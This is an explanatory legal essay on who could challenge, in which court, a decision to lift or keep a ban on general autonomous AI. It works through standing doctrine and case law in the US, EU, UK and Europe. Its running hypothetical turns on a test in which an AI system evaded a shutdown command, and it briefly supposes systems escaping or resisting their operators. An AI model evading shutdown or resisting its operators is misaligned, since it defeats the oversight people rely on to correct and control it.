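# Appeal and judicial review of decisions to lift or retain an AI ban

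## What decisions could be challenged, and what review means

An AI ban is a legal prohibition on building general autonomous AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work and act for long periods without a person directing each step. It can be set out in national law, a treaty or both. If its drafters intend it to end one day, they have to set conditions for lifting it, and an official body has to decide whether they are met. This is a certification decision. Firms would have billions at stake, and some researchers think everyone's life is at stake too, so those who dislike the decision will look for a court, tribunal or council of states that can change it.

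No country appears to have an AI ban in force, though the evidence is good only for the United States and the United Kingdom. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, aimed at systems that surpass people across most fields. Both versions were still in committee in early November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Private members' bills like his very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers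 seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support Sobel's bill.

A treaty ban has been proposed but not adopted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, published a draft in November 2025 for the United States and China to sign first. MIRI's *Summary* outlines its fifteen articles. Its prospects are poor for now. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". So no court has a certification decision to rule on yet, and any account of how a challenge would go has to be based on drafts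 like this one and on lawsuits over other restricted technologies.

### Four decisions

A body in charge of an AI ban can lift it, refuse to lift it, lift it in part, grant someone an exception, or never decide.

A challenge to a decision to lift a ban depends on what the decision-maker was required to find, which may be less than challengers expect. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of their bill, distinguishes a ban on superintelligence with no end date from a pause on "advanced AI" that lasts until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. Only Congress could end the ban, and no official has anything to certify. The pause ends once the regulator is ready, without anyone having to find that advanced AI is safe. Safety is considered afterwards, model by model, because developers would still need government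 authorisation, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. A safety group that sued over the end of the pause might therefore have to argue about whether the regulator had its staff and rules in place.

A refusal to lift the ban is in one respect the easiest decision to challenge, because it normally comes with reasons that a challenger can dispute one by one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, has no clause for ending the ban and none on appeals, but it does provide for a similar decision on a smaller scale. If a dangerous skill in an AI system neared a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop an activity for up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew the order only after reviewing it and laying a statement of reasons before Parliament. Each renewal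 would be a new decision to retain a restriction, with its own reasons that a challenger could dispute.

A ban can be partly lifted without any announcement. The pause in the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the secretary of the new department would adjust that figure every year. If the secretary raised it tenfold, systems trained with at least 10²⁵ but fewer than 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered, even though the pause would formally continue. The more familiar form of partial lifting is an exception for a particular project. MIRI's draft would let the treaty's technical body authorise specialised training runs for safety research or medicine. The likely challenger to such a decision is a competitor who asks why somebody else got the exception.

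A government can also retain a ban by doing nothing. Because the American pause lasts until the department is fully staffed and has made its rules, an administration could prolong it by never filling the posts, without making any finding. Challengers would then have no document to contest and no date on which the wrong occurred. The US Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the challenger must first show that the agency had a duty to act. Some designs give nobody such a duty. A bill that reached the U.S. Senate (2026) in March would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation protecting the public from the dangers of AI. An American court cannot order Congress to legislate, so nobody could challenge Congress's inaction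 under that design, though a court might examine other parts of the statute.

### A hypothetical commission

Suppose a country has banned general autonomous AI by statute and has joined a treaty with the same prohibition. The statute creates a national commission, which certifies after a year of hearings and tests that the conditions for lifting the ban are met. The ban will end in 90 days, but a treaty council of member states must confirm the finding.

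Five parties have an interest in the decision. A barred developer wants to build the prohibited systems. It welcomes the certification, and would have gone to court over a refusal, a long silence or an exception that left it out. A rival firm sells weaker systems that the ban permits. It has benefited from the ban and wants it to continue, or at least does not want the developer to start first. A safety group thinks the commission has misread the tests. A resident has no special knowledge or commercial stake, and faces the same risk as her neighbours. She might oppose the lift out of fear, or support it because she is ill and hopes the new systems will find a treatment. A foreign state worries about what someone will build across its border, and can cite the treaty.

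### Three kinds of review

Suppose the safety group has found a test in which a system evaded its shutdown command, and the commission's report never mentions that test. The kind of review available determines what happens next.

In a merits appeal, a second body decides the question afresh and may replace the original decision with its own. It would look at the test, probably hear experts on both sides, and decide whether the conditions are met. Australia has a general tribunal of this kind, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace an official's decision without finding that the official made an error.

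Judicial review is narrower than an appeal because the court checks whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, without deciding the question afresh. The judges would ask whether the commission had to consider the shutdown test and whether its explanation makes sense without the test. If the commission fails on either point, the court can cancel the certification (called "vacatur" in American law), and the commission has to decide again. It may well reach the same answer with a better report, as people who win a judicial review often find.

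In dispute settlement between states, a foreign state would challenge the country's compliance with the treaty rather than the commission's certification itself. It would usually do so before a panel of adjudicators whom the parties or an institution appoint for that one dispute. A panel can find a breach and call on the country to comply, but it cannot normally cancel the certification, which remains valid in national law until a national authority withdraws it. The pressure to comply comes from whatever the treaty lets other states do in response. Not every treaty provides independent adjudicators. Under MIRI's draft, the council of member states may act as arbitrator, even though its first two members, the United States and China, are also the most likely parties to a serious dispute. An established tribunal can also stop functioning, as the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization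 (WTO) did in December 2019.

For the two national routes, the commission's four possible decisions lead to different results when a challenger wins:

| Decision | Successful merits appeal | Successful judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | The appeal body finds that the conditions are not met; the ban remains | The court cancels the certification; the ban remains while the commission decides again |
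| Refusal | The appeal body certifies; the national ban can end | The court cancels the refusal; the ban still remains while the commission decides again |
| Partial lift or exception | The appeal body widens, narrows or removes the exception | The court cancels the exception or its unlawful part; the commission redraws it |
| No decision | The appeal body decides instead, if the statute treats silence as refusal | The court orders the commission to decide, without telling it what to decide |

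Judicial review favours keeping the ban. If a safety group gets a certification cancelled, the ban stays in place, at least for a while, whereas a developer that successfully challenges a refusal only gets a new decision from the same commission. American courts, however, sometimes leave an unlawful decision in force while the agency repairs it. A merits appeal doesn't favour either side, which is a reason for developers to prefer it and for cautious drafters to leave it out. Neither route would settle the treaty question in the hypothetical, because even if a tribunal certified in the commission's place, the council would still have to confirm.

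### Two ways to be wrong

The commission can err by lifting the ban before the conditions are met or by retaining it after they are. According to the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, said in support of the American bill that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". He concluded that nobody should gamble. But a needless ban would give up the chance of it going extremely right.

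A decision to lift the ban wrongly becomes harder to undo over time. For some weeks or months after the ban ends, nobody will have finished training a new system, so a court can restore the ban with only time lost. Once a system exists, the state has to find it and shut it down. If someone has copied its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, the state has to find every copy, and the weights fit on ordinary storage. The drafters anticipated this problem. According to Tom's Guide, the American department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or rendered inoperative. Under ControlAI's draft, a convicted developer would forfeit weights, copies, derivatives and backups for destruction. The authorities could use either power only on copies they can find. A system capable of resisting its operators would be worse still, since it might act before any judge did.

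Wrongly keeping a ban does harm every year until the ban ends. Ending it reverses the policy but doesn't help a patient who died in the meantime. The amount of harm depends partly on how widely the ban reaches. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would prohibit. If so, a mistaken refusal to lift the ban would deprive people of tools they now have, as well as ones they might have had. Other critics warn that a slowdown would weaken American competitiveness. A ban also gains supporters over time, because the rival firm builds its business on it, holders of exceptions face few new competitors, and the commission's staff owe it their jobs. All of them will be involved when someone next proposes to end it.

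Review helps guard against both lifting the ban wrongly and retaining it wrongly. A commission that hears mostly from developers and from a government eager for growth might lift the ban too readily, and judges would make the shutdown test harder to ignore by demanding an answer to it. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but would never meet the people a delayed medicine might have saved, has every reason to wait another year. A court can at least require that official to make a decision and explain it. ControlAI's draft offers a small example of guarding against both errors. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary must set out evidence that the precautions are adequate and that they restrict no more than the threat requires. A challenger on either side could start with that evidence.

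Whether decisions to lift the ban should be reviewed depends heavily on how much harm a wrong lift would do. Suppose, for illustration, that one certification in twenty is wrong, that review catches one in five of the wrong ones, and that every review keeps the ban in place for an extra year. Out of a hundred certifications, review then prevents one wrong lift and delays ninety-five correct ones by a year. On those figures, review is worthwhile only if one wrong lift does more harm than all of those delays combined. Someone who expects a wrong lift to kill everyone would accept the delays, but someone who expects a bad but containable accident would not. This calculation leaves out the correct certifications that judges would overturn by mistake, which weaken the case for review, and the extra care a commission would take if it knew judges would read its report, which strengthens it.

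Delay is thus the most measurable objection, but whether it prolongs the ban depends on a stay, an order that suspends a decision while a challenge to it is heard. If the certification is stayed, the ban continues while the case is heard. Without a stay, the ban can end on day 90 if the council has confirmed, and the developer may finish training before the judges rule.

The objection that judges lack expertise is strongest for merits appeals, where the appeal body has to decide what the shutdown test proves. A drafter can put scientists on that body. On judicial review, judges need to follow the commission's reasoning rather than redo the science, but they may then approve a wrong decision because it was well written. Secrecy makes both kinds of challenge harder. Under ControlAI's draft, an inspector could test a developer's system without letting the developer observe, and could forbid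 the developer to keep the detailed results. MIRI also proposes to keep the details of the treaty body's model tests secret by default. Secrecy is useful because a developer that knows the test can train its system to pass. But a developer cannot easily dispute a result it is not allowed to see, and an outside group would probably know even less.

Tactical litigation is harder to prevent. A rival firm can challenge the certification on legitimate safety grounds to gain a year's head start, and a foreign state can bring a treaty complaint to slow a competitor's industry. Judges cannot dismiss a sound argument just because the person making it hopes to profit, and sometimes only the self-interested party has the money and technical staff to find the flaw. A short filing deadline and an early ruling on weak claims would reduce the benefit of suing merely to delay. They would also disadvantage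 residents, who need longer than companies to find a lawyer and an expert.

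## Who may bring a challenge

All five parties in the hypothetical have a motive to challenge the commission's decision in court, but they also need standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. If the safety group lacks standing, the judges will never consider whether the commission overlooked the shutdown test. Judicial review tends to favour keeping the ban, but American standing rules favour lifting it, because they make it much easier to challenge a refusal to lift the ban than a decision to lift it.

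### The American test

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The US Supreme Court has derived from those words a test that Congress cannot waive, usually stated as it was in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A claimant must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either present or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the conduct the claimant complains of, and it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a favourable ruling would redress it.

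Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife concerned federal agencies' duty to consult the Interior Secretary before funding projects that might harm endangered species. In 1986 the government decided that the duty applied only in the United States and on the high seas, and conservation groups sued. They relied on two members. Joyce Kelly had been to Egypt and hoped to return and see a Nile crocodile. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards there, but when lawyers asked for a date, she said only that there was a civil war and it would not be next year. Justice Scalia wrote that such "some day" intentions do not amount to an imminent injury. Justice Kennedy agreed, though he conceded that it might seem trivial to make the two women buy plane tickets. Six justices found that the groups lacked standing. Justice Stevens thought they had standing but voted against them because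 he read the statute as the government did. Justices Blackmun and O'Connor dissented.

The test favours the barred developer because, as Scalia explained, injury and remedy are ordinarily in little doubt when the government regulates the claimant itself. The developer wants to build a system, the law forbids it, and the commission has refused to lift the prohibition. The developer doesn't have to prove that the commission would decide differently the second time.

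Somebody who objects to the government's treatment of another person has a "substantially more difficult" task. To challenge a lift, the resident would have to show that the developer will use its new freedom, that the resulting system will be dangerous, that its safeguards will fail, and that the harm will reach her reasonably soon. Most of those steps depend on choices by people who are not before the court. She also has to show that cancelling the certification would protect her, which is hard if a developer abroad would build much the same system anyway. Four justices in *Lujan* similarly noted that an American agency was paying less than a tenth of the cost of the Sri Lankan project, so withdrawing the money might not have saved any elephants.

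The resident's claim does not fail just because everybody shares her risk. Scalia distinguished a general complaint that officials are breaking the law, which nobody can bring, from a concrete injury that many people suffer, as in a mass accident. Kennedy wrote that the number of injured people does not matter as long as the claimant is one of them. Death is a concrete injury. Her main difficulty is proving that it is likely enough and near enough, although a federal appeals court accepted a small added health risk as an injury in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). Experts disagree widely about how probable an AI catastrophe is, so a judge deciding whether to hear her case would have to form a view on much of what the commission spent a year examining.

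A footnote in *Lujan* gives the resident some support. Under it, a person who lives beside the site of a planned dam can sue over a missing environmental study, even if the study might not change the decision and the dam will take years to finish. The law relaxes the requirements of immediacy and redress for the dam's neighbor because the procedure exists to protect people in that position. Someone at the other end of the country has no such claim. If an AI statute required the commission to publish a safety study before lifting the ban, the resident could argue that lifting it exposes everyone to danger, as a dam does the people beside it. No court has had to decide whether that argument works, and accepting it would be a large step.

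### Challenging a loosened restriction

The closest U.S. precedent for challenging a decision to lift a ban is the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the abortion drug mifepristone in 2000 under tight conditions. In 2016 it extended the permitted use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, reduced the required visits from three to one, and allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe the drug. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for the remaining visit. Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion sued. Lower courts ruled partly in their favour, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that they had no standing.

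The doctors neither prescribed nor took the drug, so they had to find another way to show that the looser rules would harm them. They argued that more women would arrive with complications and that doctors would have to complete abortions against their consciences. Justice Kavanaugh answered that federal law already allows doctors to refuse. They also argued that these patients would take up their time and raise their insurance costs. He replied that an emergency doctor cannot sue over a higher speed limit merely because more crash victims may come in. The associations had spent money on studies and petitions, but Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

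That last point would hurt the safety group most. Even if it had spent millions on its own analysis of the shutdown test and knew more about the test than anyone outside the commission, that would not help it establish standing. It could still sue on behalf of a member who had standing personally, but that member would face the same problems of proof as the resident. The group also could not rely on the argument that no one else would be able to challenge a lift. The justices rejected that argument, which they called "if not us, who?", and said that the Constitution may leave some disputes to politics.

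The resident can distinguish her case from the doctors' because nobody can opt out of being near an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, whereas the doctors could not be physically injured by a drug they did not take. This answers part of the ruling, but she would still need to show a predictable chain of events from the certification to her injury.

A rival firm is better placed to sue than a group concerned about safety. Kavanaugh listed competitors among the businesses that may suffer an economic injury when the government regulates someone else too little, and he noted that the doctors did not sponsor a competing drug. A company that expects to lose customers to the developer's new system fits that description. A court may therefore hear safety arguments from a company protecting its sales while turning away the safety group.

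### Challenging a refusal

In *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide who could challenge a decision to keep a product off the market. The FDA had refused to authorise the company's Vuse Alto e-cigarettes. The company challenged the refusal together with a Houston shop and a Mississippi association of petrol stations and convenience stores. The statute gave a right of review to "any person adversely affected" by a refusal, and the FDA argued that only the applicant qualified.

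The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett reasoned that the retailers lose their sales after a refusal and face criminal penalties if they sell the product anyway. She thought Congress would have written "applicant" if it had meant only the applicant. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented. In her view, Congress had set up a procedure between the manufacturer and the agency, given retailers no rights or role in it, and provided review to protect the manufacturer's interests.

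The dispute was about who could bring a challenge under this statute, a separate requirement from Article III standing. The claimant's interest must at least arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects or regulates. This test is lenient and could allow many companies besides the developer to challenge a refusal to lift an AI ban. If the AI statute used the same wording, a cloud provider that had contracted to sell access to the prohibited system would resemble the Houston shop. A chip supplier might also qualify, but it would have to show that it had actually lost orders.

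The zone-of-interests test could be an obstacle for a rival that wants the ban to continue, because it excludes claimants whose interests are at odds with the law's purpose. Courts have ruled both ways. Barrett cited a 1940 decision that allowed a radio station's competitor to challenge its licence. But in 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington turned away a trade association of firms selling advanced hazardous-waste treatment, which stood to profit from stricter rules. A rival's prospects would improve if the AI statute listed fair competition among its aims.

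The tobacco statute also sets different rules for different decisions. Anyone adversely affected can challenge a refusal, but when the FDA withdraws an approval, only the holder of that approval can sue. The FDA objected that this made little sense, since shops depend more heavily on products they already sell. Barrett answered that Congress had chosen the words. An AI ban could likewise allow many people to challenge a decision to lift it and few to challenge a refusal, or the reverse, subject to Article III.

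### Becoming a party first

Some statutes give the right of review only to a "party", and the agency may have a large say in who becomes one. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) concerned a licence for a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state submitted comments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fasken Land and Minerals, a Texas landowner, asked to join the licensing proceeding, but the commission refused. Fasken challenged that refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost. When the commission granted the licence in 2021, Texas and Fasken both went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit held they could challenge action beyond the agency's powers whether or not they had been parties.

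The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Texas can’t go to court to block nuclear storage site, justices rule* (2025) quotes Justice Kavanaugh as writing that a party is either the licence applicant or someone who has "successfully intervened in the licensing proceeding". Texas and Fasken were neither. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He thought both had participated enough to count as parties, and objected to letting an agency use its own rules on participation to determine who may take it to court.

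Gorsuch's worry would apply more strongly to an AI commission under political pressure to lift the ban. If the statute let only parties seek review, the commission could refuse to admit the safety group to its hearings and later argue that the group had no right to sue. The group would have to contest its exclusion at once, perhaps a year before anybody knew whether the ban would end. If it waited for the certification, it would probably be too late, even if a member could prove an Article III injury.

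### States as challengers

Texas lost because of a statute's wording, and a state can do better under a more generous statute. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts argued that rising seas were submerging its coast, much of which the state owned. The Court allowed it to sue by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that states deserve "special solicitude" because they gave up powers they might otherwise use to protect themselves when they joined the union, and because Congress had given them a right to challenge this kind of decision. American cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but the Court held that a ruling that slowed the harm a little would be sufficient redress.

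Chief Justice Roberts, for the four dissenters, thought that global warming harms humanity in general and that Massachusetts could not trace any particular loss of land to the agency's inaction. He also doubted that American rules would help while other countries' emissions kept growing. A defendant could raise each of these objections in a suit over an AI certification. A state that feared a future AI system might also be unable to show any harm comparable to the coast Massachusetts had already lost. The justices have also become less receptive to suits by states. In 2023 they held, eight to one, that Texas and Louisiana could not challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants.

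A state such as California might therefore be the American claimant best placed to challenge a decision to lift the ban, particularly if the AI statute gave states an express right to sue. The foreign state in the hypothetical cannot rely on *Massachusetts* in the same way, because it never gave up any powers to the federal government. It would need its own injury and a statute that let foreign governments sue over it.

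### The European and British tests

If a body of the European Union made the certification decision, the barred developer might have trouble challenging it too. The EU treaties allow a person or company to challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice interpreted those words in *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), a case about a refusal to relax a restriction. Plaumann, a clementine importer, sued after the European Commission refused to let West Germany lower its import duty on clementines. The judges held that a decision concerns a claimant individually only if it affects him because of attributes peculiar to him, or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else, much as if the decision had named him. Plaumann failed because anybody could become a clementine importer.

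A developer that applied for certification in its own name and was refused could challenge the refusal. A developer that was only one of the class of barred firms would be closer to the claimant in Plaumann, because anybody can, at least in theory, found an AI company. Since 2009 the treaties have relaxed the test, requiring only direct concern for some general measures that are not legislation and that apply without further steps. But direct concern normally means that the measure changes the claimant's own legal position, and lifting a ban changes the developer's position, not a resident's.

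The EU test is hardest to meet when a danger is widespread. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji wanted tighter EU emission targets and argued that climate change affected each of them differently. The Court of Justice held that this did not single them out. The families had pointed out that, on this approach, the more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it, but the court was unwilling to rewrite the treaty for that reason. Competitors have a better chance, since the court has sometimes allowed challenges by firms that took part in the administrative procedure and whose market position the decision seriously affected. Member states don't have to show any interest.

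British courts are far more open than American ones. A claimant for judicial review in England and Wales needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges consider how serious the issue is as well as how it affects the claimant. In a 1994 case over British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, the High Court allowed a campaign group, the World Development Movement, to sue partly because no other responsible challenger was likely to come forward. The American justices rejected almost the same argument in the mifepristone case. But in 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, another campaign group, could not challenge appointments to senior pandemic posts, although it allowed the Runnymede Trust, a race-equality charity, to pursue one of the claims. A safety group with a record of work on AI testing would probably have standing in the High Court to challenge a decision to lift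 a ban.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, took a different approach in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the four women's individual complaints because none had shown sufficiently intense exposure or a sufficiently pressing need for individual protection, but it let the association proceed. An association qualifies if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people's rights against climate change, and genuinely represents those whose lives or health are at risk, even if none of them could bring the case alone. The judges found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that the Swiss courts had wrongly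 denied the association a hearing.

This is the opposite of the American approach, under which an association that has suffered no injury itself can sue only if one of its members could have. The judges' approach suits a danger that threatens everyone a little, with no one at particular risk. However, they tied their reasoning closely to climate change, including the burden it places on later generations, so a safety group would have to persuade them to extend that reasoning to AI. They would also want evidence of the danger, and AI risk lacks the decades of settled science they could draw on for climate change.

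### How the five challengers would fare

The table applies the American and EU tests to the five parties. The EU columns assume that an EU body made the decision. The entries are predictions, since no court has ruled on an AI ban.

| Challenger | Lift, US test | Lift, EU test | Refusal, US test | Refusal, EU test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred developer | No: the lift benefits it | No: the lift benefits it | Yes | Yes if it was the applicant; otherwise uncertain |
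| Rival firm | Probably, if the statute protects commercial interests | Possible, if it took part and stands to lose heavily | No: the ban benefits it | No: the ban benefits it |
| Safety group | Only through a member with a provable injury | Very unlikely | No: it has lost nothing | No: it has lost nothing |
| Resident | Doubtful: hard to prove likely harm | Very unlikely | Doubtful, even if she is ill | Very unlikely |
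| Foreign state | Doubtful: needs its own injury | Yes if an EU member; otherwise as for a company | Doubtful: needs its own injury | Yes if an EU member; otherwise as for a company |

The resident's two American entries look alike for different reasons. She has to prove that a system will do harm if she challenges a decision to lift the ban, whereas if she is ill and challenges a refusal, she has to prove that a system nobody has built would have produced a treatment in time to help her. Patients do not need her to sue, because the developer has strong reasons to bring the case and can argue that lives are at stake. Nobody with comparable resources is certain to argue for the people who fear lifting the ban. The rival might, but it could drop the case as soon as the developer offered it a licence.

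### What a statute could add

Drafters who want wider access could write a citizen-suit clause, which gives any person the right to sue. In the United States, claimants would still need a concrete injury, because the Supreme Court held in *Lujan* that a similar clause in the Endangered Species Act could not replace one. Kennedy wrote that Congress must at least identify the injury it wants to remedy and connect it to the people who may sue. An AI statute could include a finding that an unsafe system exposes every resident to an increased risk of death, and give residents a right to the safety study on that basis. The finding would help, but in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) a five-justice majority held that judges must still decide for themselves whether an injury is real. Scalia also mentioned a cash bounty for a claimant who wins a case against a private party on the government's behalf.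 That might support suits against a developer who builds during the ban, but not a suit against the commission.

Other countries have more freedom to decide who may sue. In 2000, Australia's High Court upheld a clause that let any person sue over misleading commercial conduct, and a similar clause in an Australian AI statute would probably work as intended.

A public advocate would be an official who tests the commission's reasoning and can take the commission to court. Many American states have an office of this kind for electricity customers, who each lose too little from a bad decision to justify hiring a lawyer. The advocate could see secret test results that a campaign group could not, which would matter a great deal in a dispute over the shutdown test. The statute should name the advocate as a possible claimant, because American courts have not considered an agency acting as a regulator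 to be a person "adversely affected". Even then, some judges might object to one arm of the government suing another. The main weakness is that the advocate may decide not to sue if the government that wants the ban lifted can also dismiss the advocate or cut the office's budget.

The drafters could also make everyone who comments on a proposed certification a party. This would reverse the result in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* for an AI ban and stop the commission from choosing who can challenge it in court. It would also encourage objectors to submit evidence while the commission could still act on it. But a commenter in an American court would still need to show an injury, so the change would help Texas and Fasken more than the resident. And since comments are easy to produce in bulk, perhaps with AI, the commission could end up with a million parties. A sensible version would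 let commenters litigate only the points they had raised in their comments.

Critics of open standing object that it lets any opponent delay a decision, because each extra case gives a judge another opportunity to order a stay. In the mifepristone case, Kavanaugh warned against a system in which 330 million citizens could go to federal court whenever they thought the government had broken the law. But narrowing standing is a poor way to prevent delay. One well-funded claimant can cause as much delay as a thousand whose cases are heard together. Under the American test, that claimant is likely to be the rival firm, which has the strongest motive for delay and would remain in the case even if the safety group and the resident were kept out.

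Wider standing makes it easier for challengers to choose a sympathetic court. The FDA complained that 75% of e-cigarette appeals were reaching the Fifth Circuit through partnerships with local shops and trade groups, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Supreme Court Backs RJR, Broader Legal Challenges to FDA*. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute* (2025) reported that the government called this "remarkable" forum shopping. An AI statute could prevent forum shopping by sending every challenge to the same court.

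For an American statute, the public advocate looks like the best of these options, because a single official can bring a well-prepared case without first proving that she is personally likely to die. Party status for commenters would be a useful backstop if the advocate were too timid to bring a case. Both should allow challenges to refusals to lift the ban as well as to decisions to lift it. Otherwise patients would depend on a developer to challenge a refusal, and the developer might settle for an exception that covered only its own project.

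## Which national court hears the case, and which decisions escape review

A challenger with standing still needs a decision that a court has power to review. In the United States, that power depends mainly on who made the decision. If the commission lifts the AI ban, judges can review its reasoning. If the president lifts it on the commission's advice, judges mostly cannot review the reasoning. If Congress lifts it by statute, judges can review only whether the statute is constitutional.

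### Agency, president or Congress

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allows challenges to "final agency action", meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The hypothetical commission's certification should qualify, because it starts the 90 days after which the ban ends. Government lawyers might reply that nothing changes until the treaty council confirms the finding. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where a wildlife agency's opinion was formally only advice to another agency, which could hardly ignore it.

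A commission's finding can escape review if the president makes the final decision. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) arose after Massachusetts lost a House seat because the 1990 census counted overseas military personnel as residents of their home states. The Commerce Secretary reports the census to the president, who then tells Congress how many seats each state gets. Five justices held that the secretary's report was not final, since the president could have ordered changes to it. The president's action was final, but the Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. The statute does not mention the president, and Justice O'Connor wanted an express statement from Congress before subjecting the president to review under it.

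*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) extended this reasoning to a process that an AI statute could easily copy. An independent commission listed military bases to close, and the president had to accept or reject the whole list. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to keep the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard open, arguing that officials had withheld information and held closed meetings. The Court held that the commission's report was not final and that the APA did not cover the president's approval. A complaint that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and when a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review that decision.

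If an AI statute lets the president decide, the safety group could prove that the commission had ignored the shutdown test and still have no APA claim. A developer would also have no APA claim if the president refused to lift the ban. Drafters might want the president to decide because voters can hold a president responsible and because the decision affects relations with other treaty members, but that choice would rule out most judicial review.

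Courts can still stop officials from carrying out a presidential order that has no legal basis, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when President Truman seized the steel mills. That remedy helps a company under a ban more than someone who wants the ban kept, because officials need to do very little to lift a ban, and judges rarely order the government to prosecute.

Some statutes give the president powers that other officials exercise in practice. The Defense Production Act, for example, gives the president broad authority over industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, presidents have delegated the Act's information-gathering power to the Commerce Department, but the president must personally make certain findings before granting subsidies. If an AI ban rested on delegated presidential power, a challenger would argue that the department is subject to APA review like any other agency.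 Lower courts have disagreed about whether the president's immunity from that review extends to officials exercising delegated power.

Congress can end a ban without any certification. In 2010 a federal judge in Montana cancelled an Interior Department rule that had removed grey wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains from the endangered species list. The next year Congress put a clause in a budget act that required the department to reissue the rule and barred courts from reviewing it. A federal appeals court upheld the clause in 2012 because Congress had changed the law, which it is entitled to do. If a safety group won its case against the commission, Congress could likewise end the AI ban a few months later.

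The resident would then have only a constitutional argument, and probably a weak one, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private violence. A developer challenging a statutory ban would have more to argue, for instance that the First Amendment protects writing and publishing some software, though it is much less clear whether that protection extends to training a dangerous system.

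### What "shall certify" requires

Even when an agency makes the decision, a court can order it to certify only if the statute creates a duty to do so. Wildlife groups tried to enforce such a duty in *Japan Whaling Assn. v. American Cetacean Soc.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1986. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits but cannot punish anyone for exceeding them, and a member that objects in time is not bound by them. Congress therefore added penalties. Under a 1971 law, the Commerce Secretary had to certify to the president any country whose fishing "diminish[ed] the effectiveness" of a conservation programme, and the president could then restrict its fish exports. Secretaries certified countries over whaling five times. No president imposed sanctions, though the threat did extract promises. Congress lost patience and made the penalty for whaling automatic. Once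 the secretary certified a country, the State Department had to cut its fishing allocation in American waters by at least half.

Japan objected to a zero quota for sperm whales and to a coming moratorium on commercial whaling. In November 1984 the secretary made a deal with Japan. Japan could take up to 400 sperm whales in each of two seasons and 200 in each of the next two, and would give up commercial whaling by April 1988. In return, the United States would not certify Japan. The wildlife groups sued to compel certification and won in both lower courts.

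The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice White first rejected an argument by Japanese whaling associations that judges should not decide the case because it concerned foreign relations. He wrote that interpreting a statute is ordinary work for a court, even when the answer has political consequences. A treaty would therefore not by itself prevent American courts from reviewing an AI certification.

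White then held that the duty to certify arose only after the secretary had determined that Japan's whaling diminished the effectiveness of the whaling convention. Congress had neither defined "diminish the effectiveness" nor listed the factors to consider. The secretary could therefore conclude that a firm promise to stop would protect whales better than penalties that might leave Japan whaling anyway. White thought Congress could easily have said so if it had wanted certification for every deliberate breach of a quota. He noted that Congress had not adopted a 1984 proposal under which countries that went on whaling without permission "shall be deemed to be certified".

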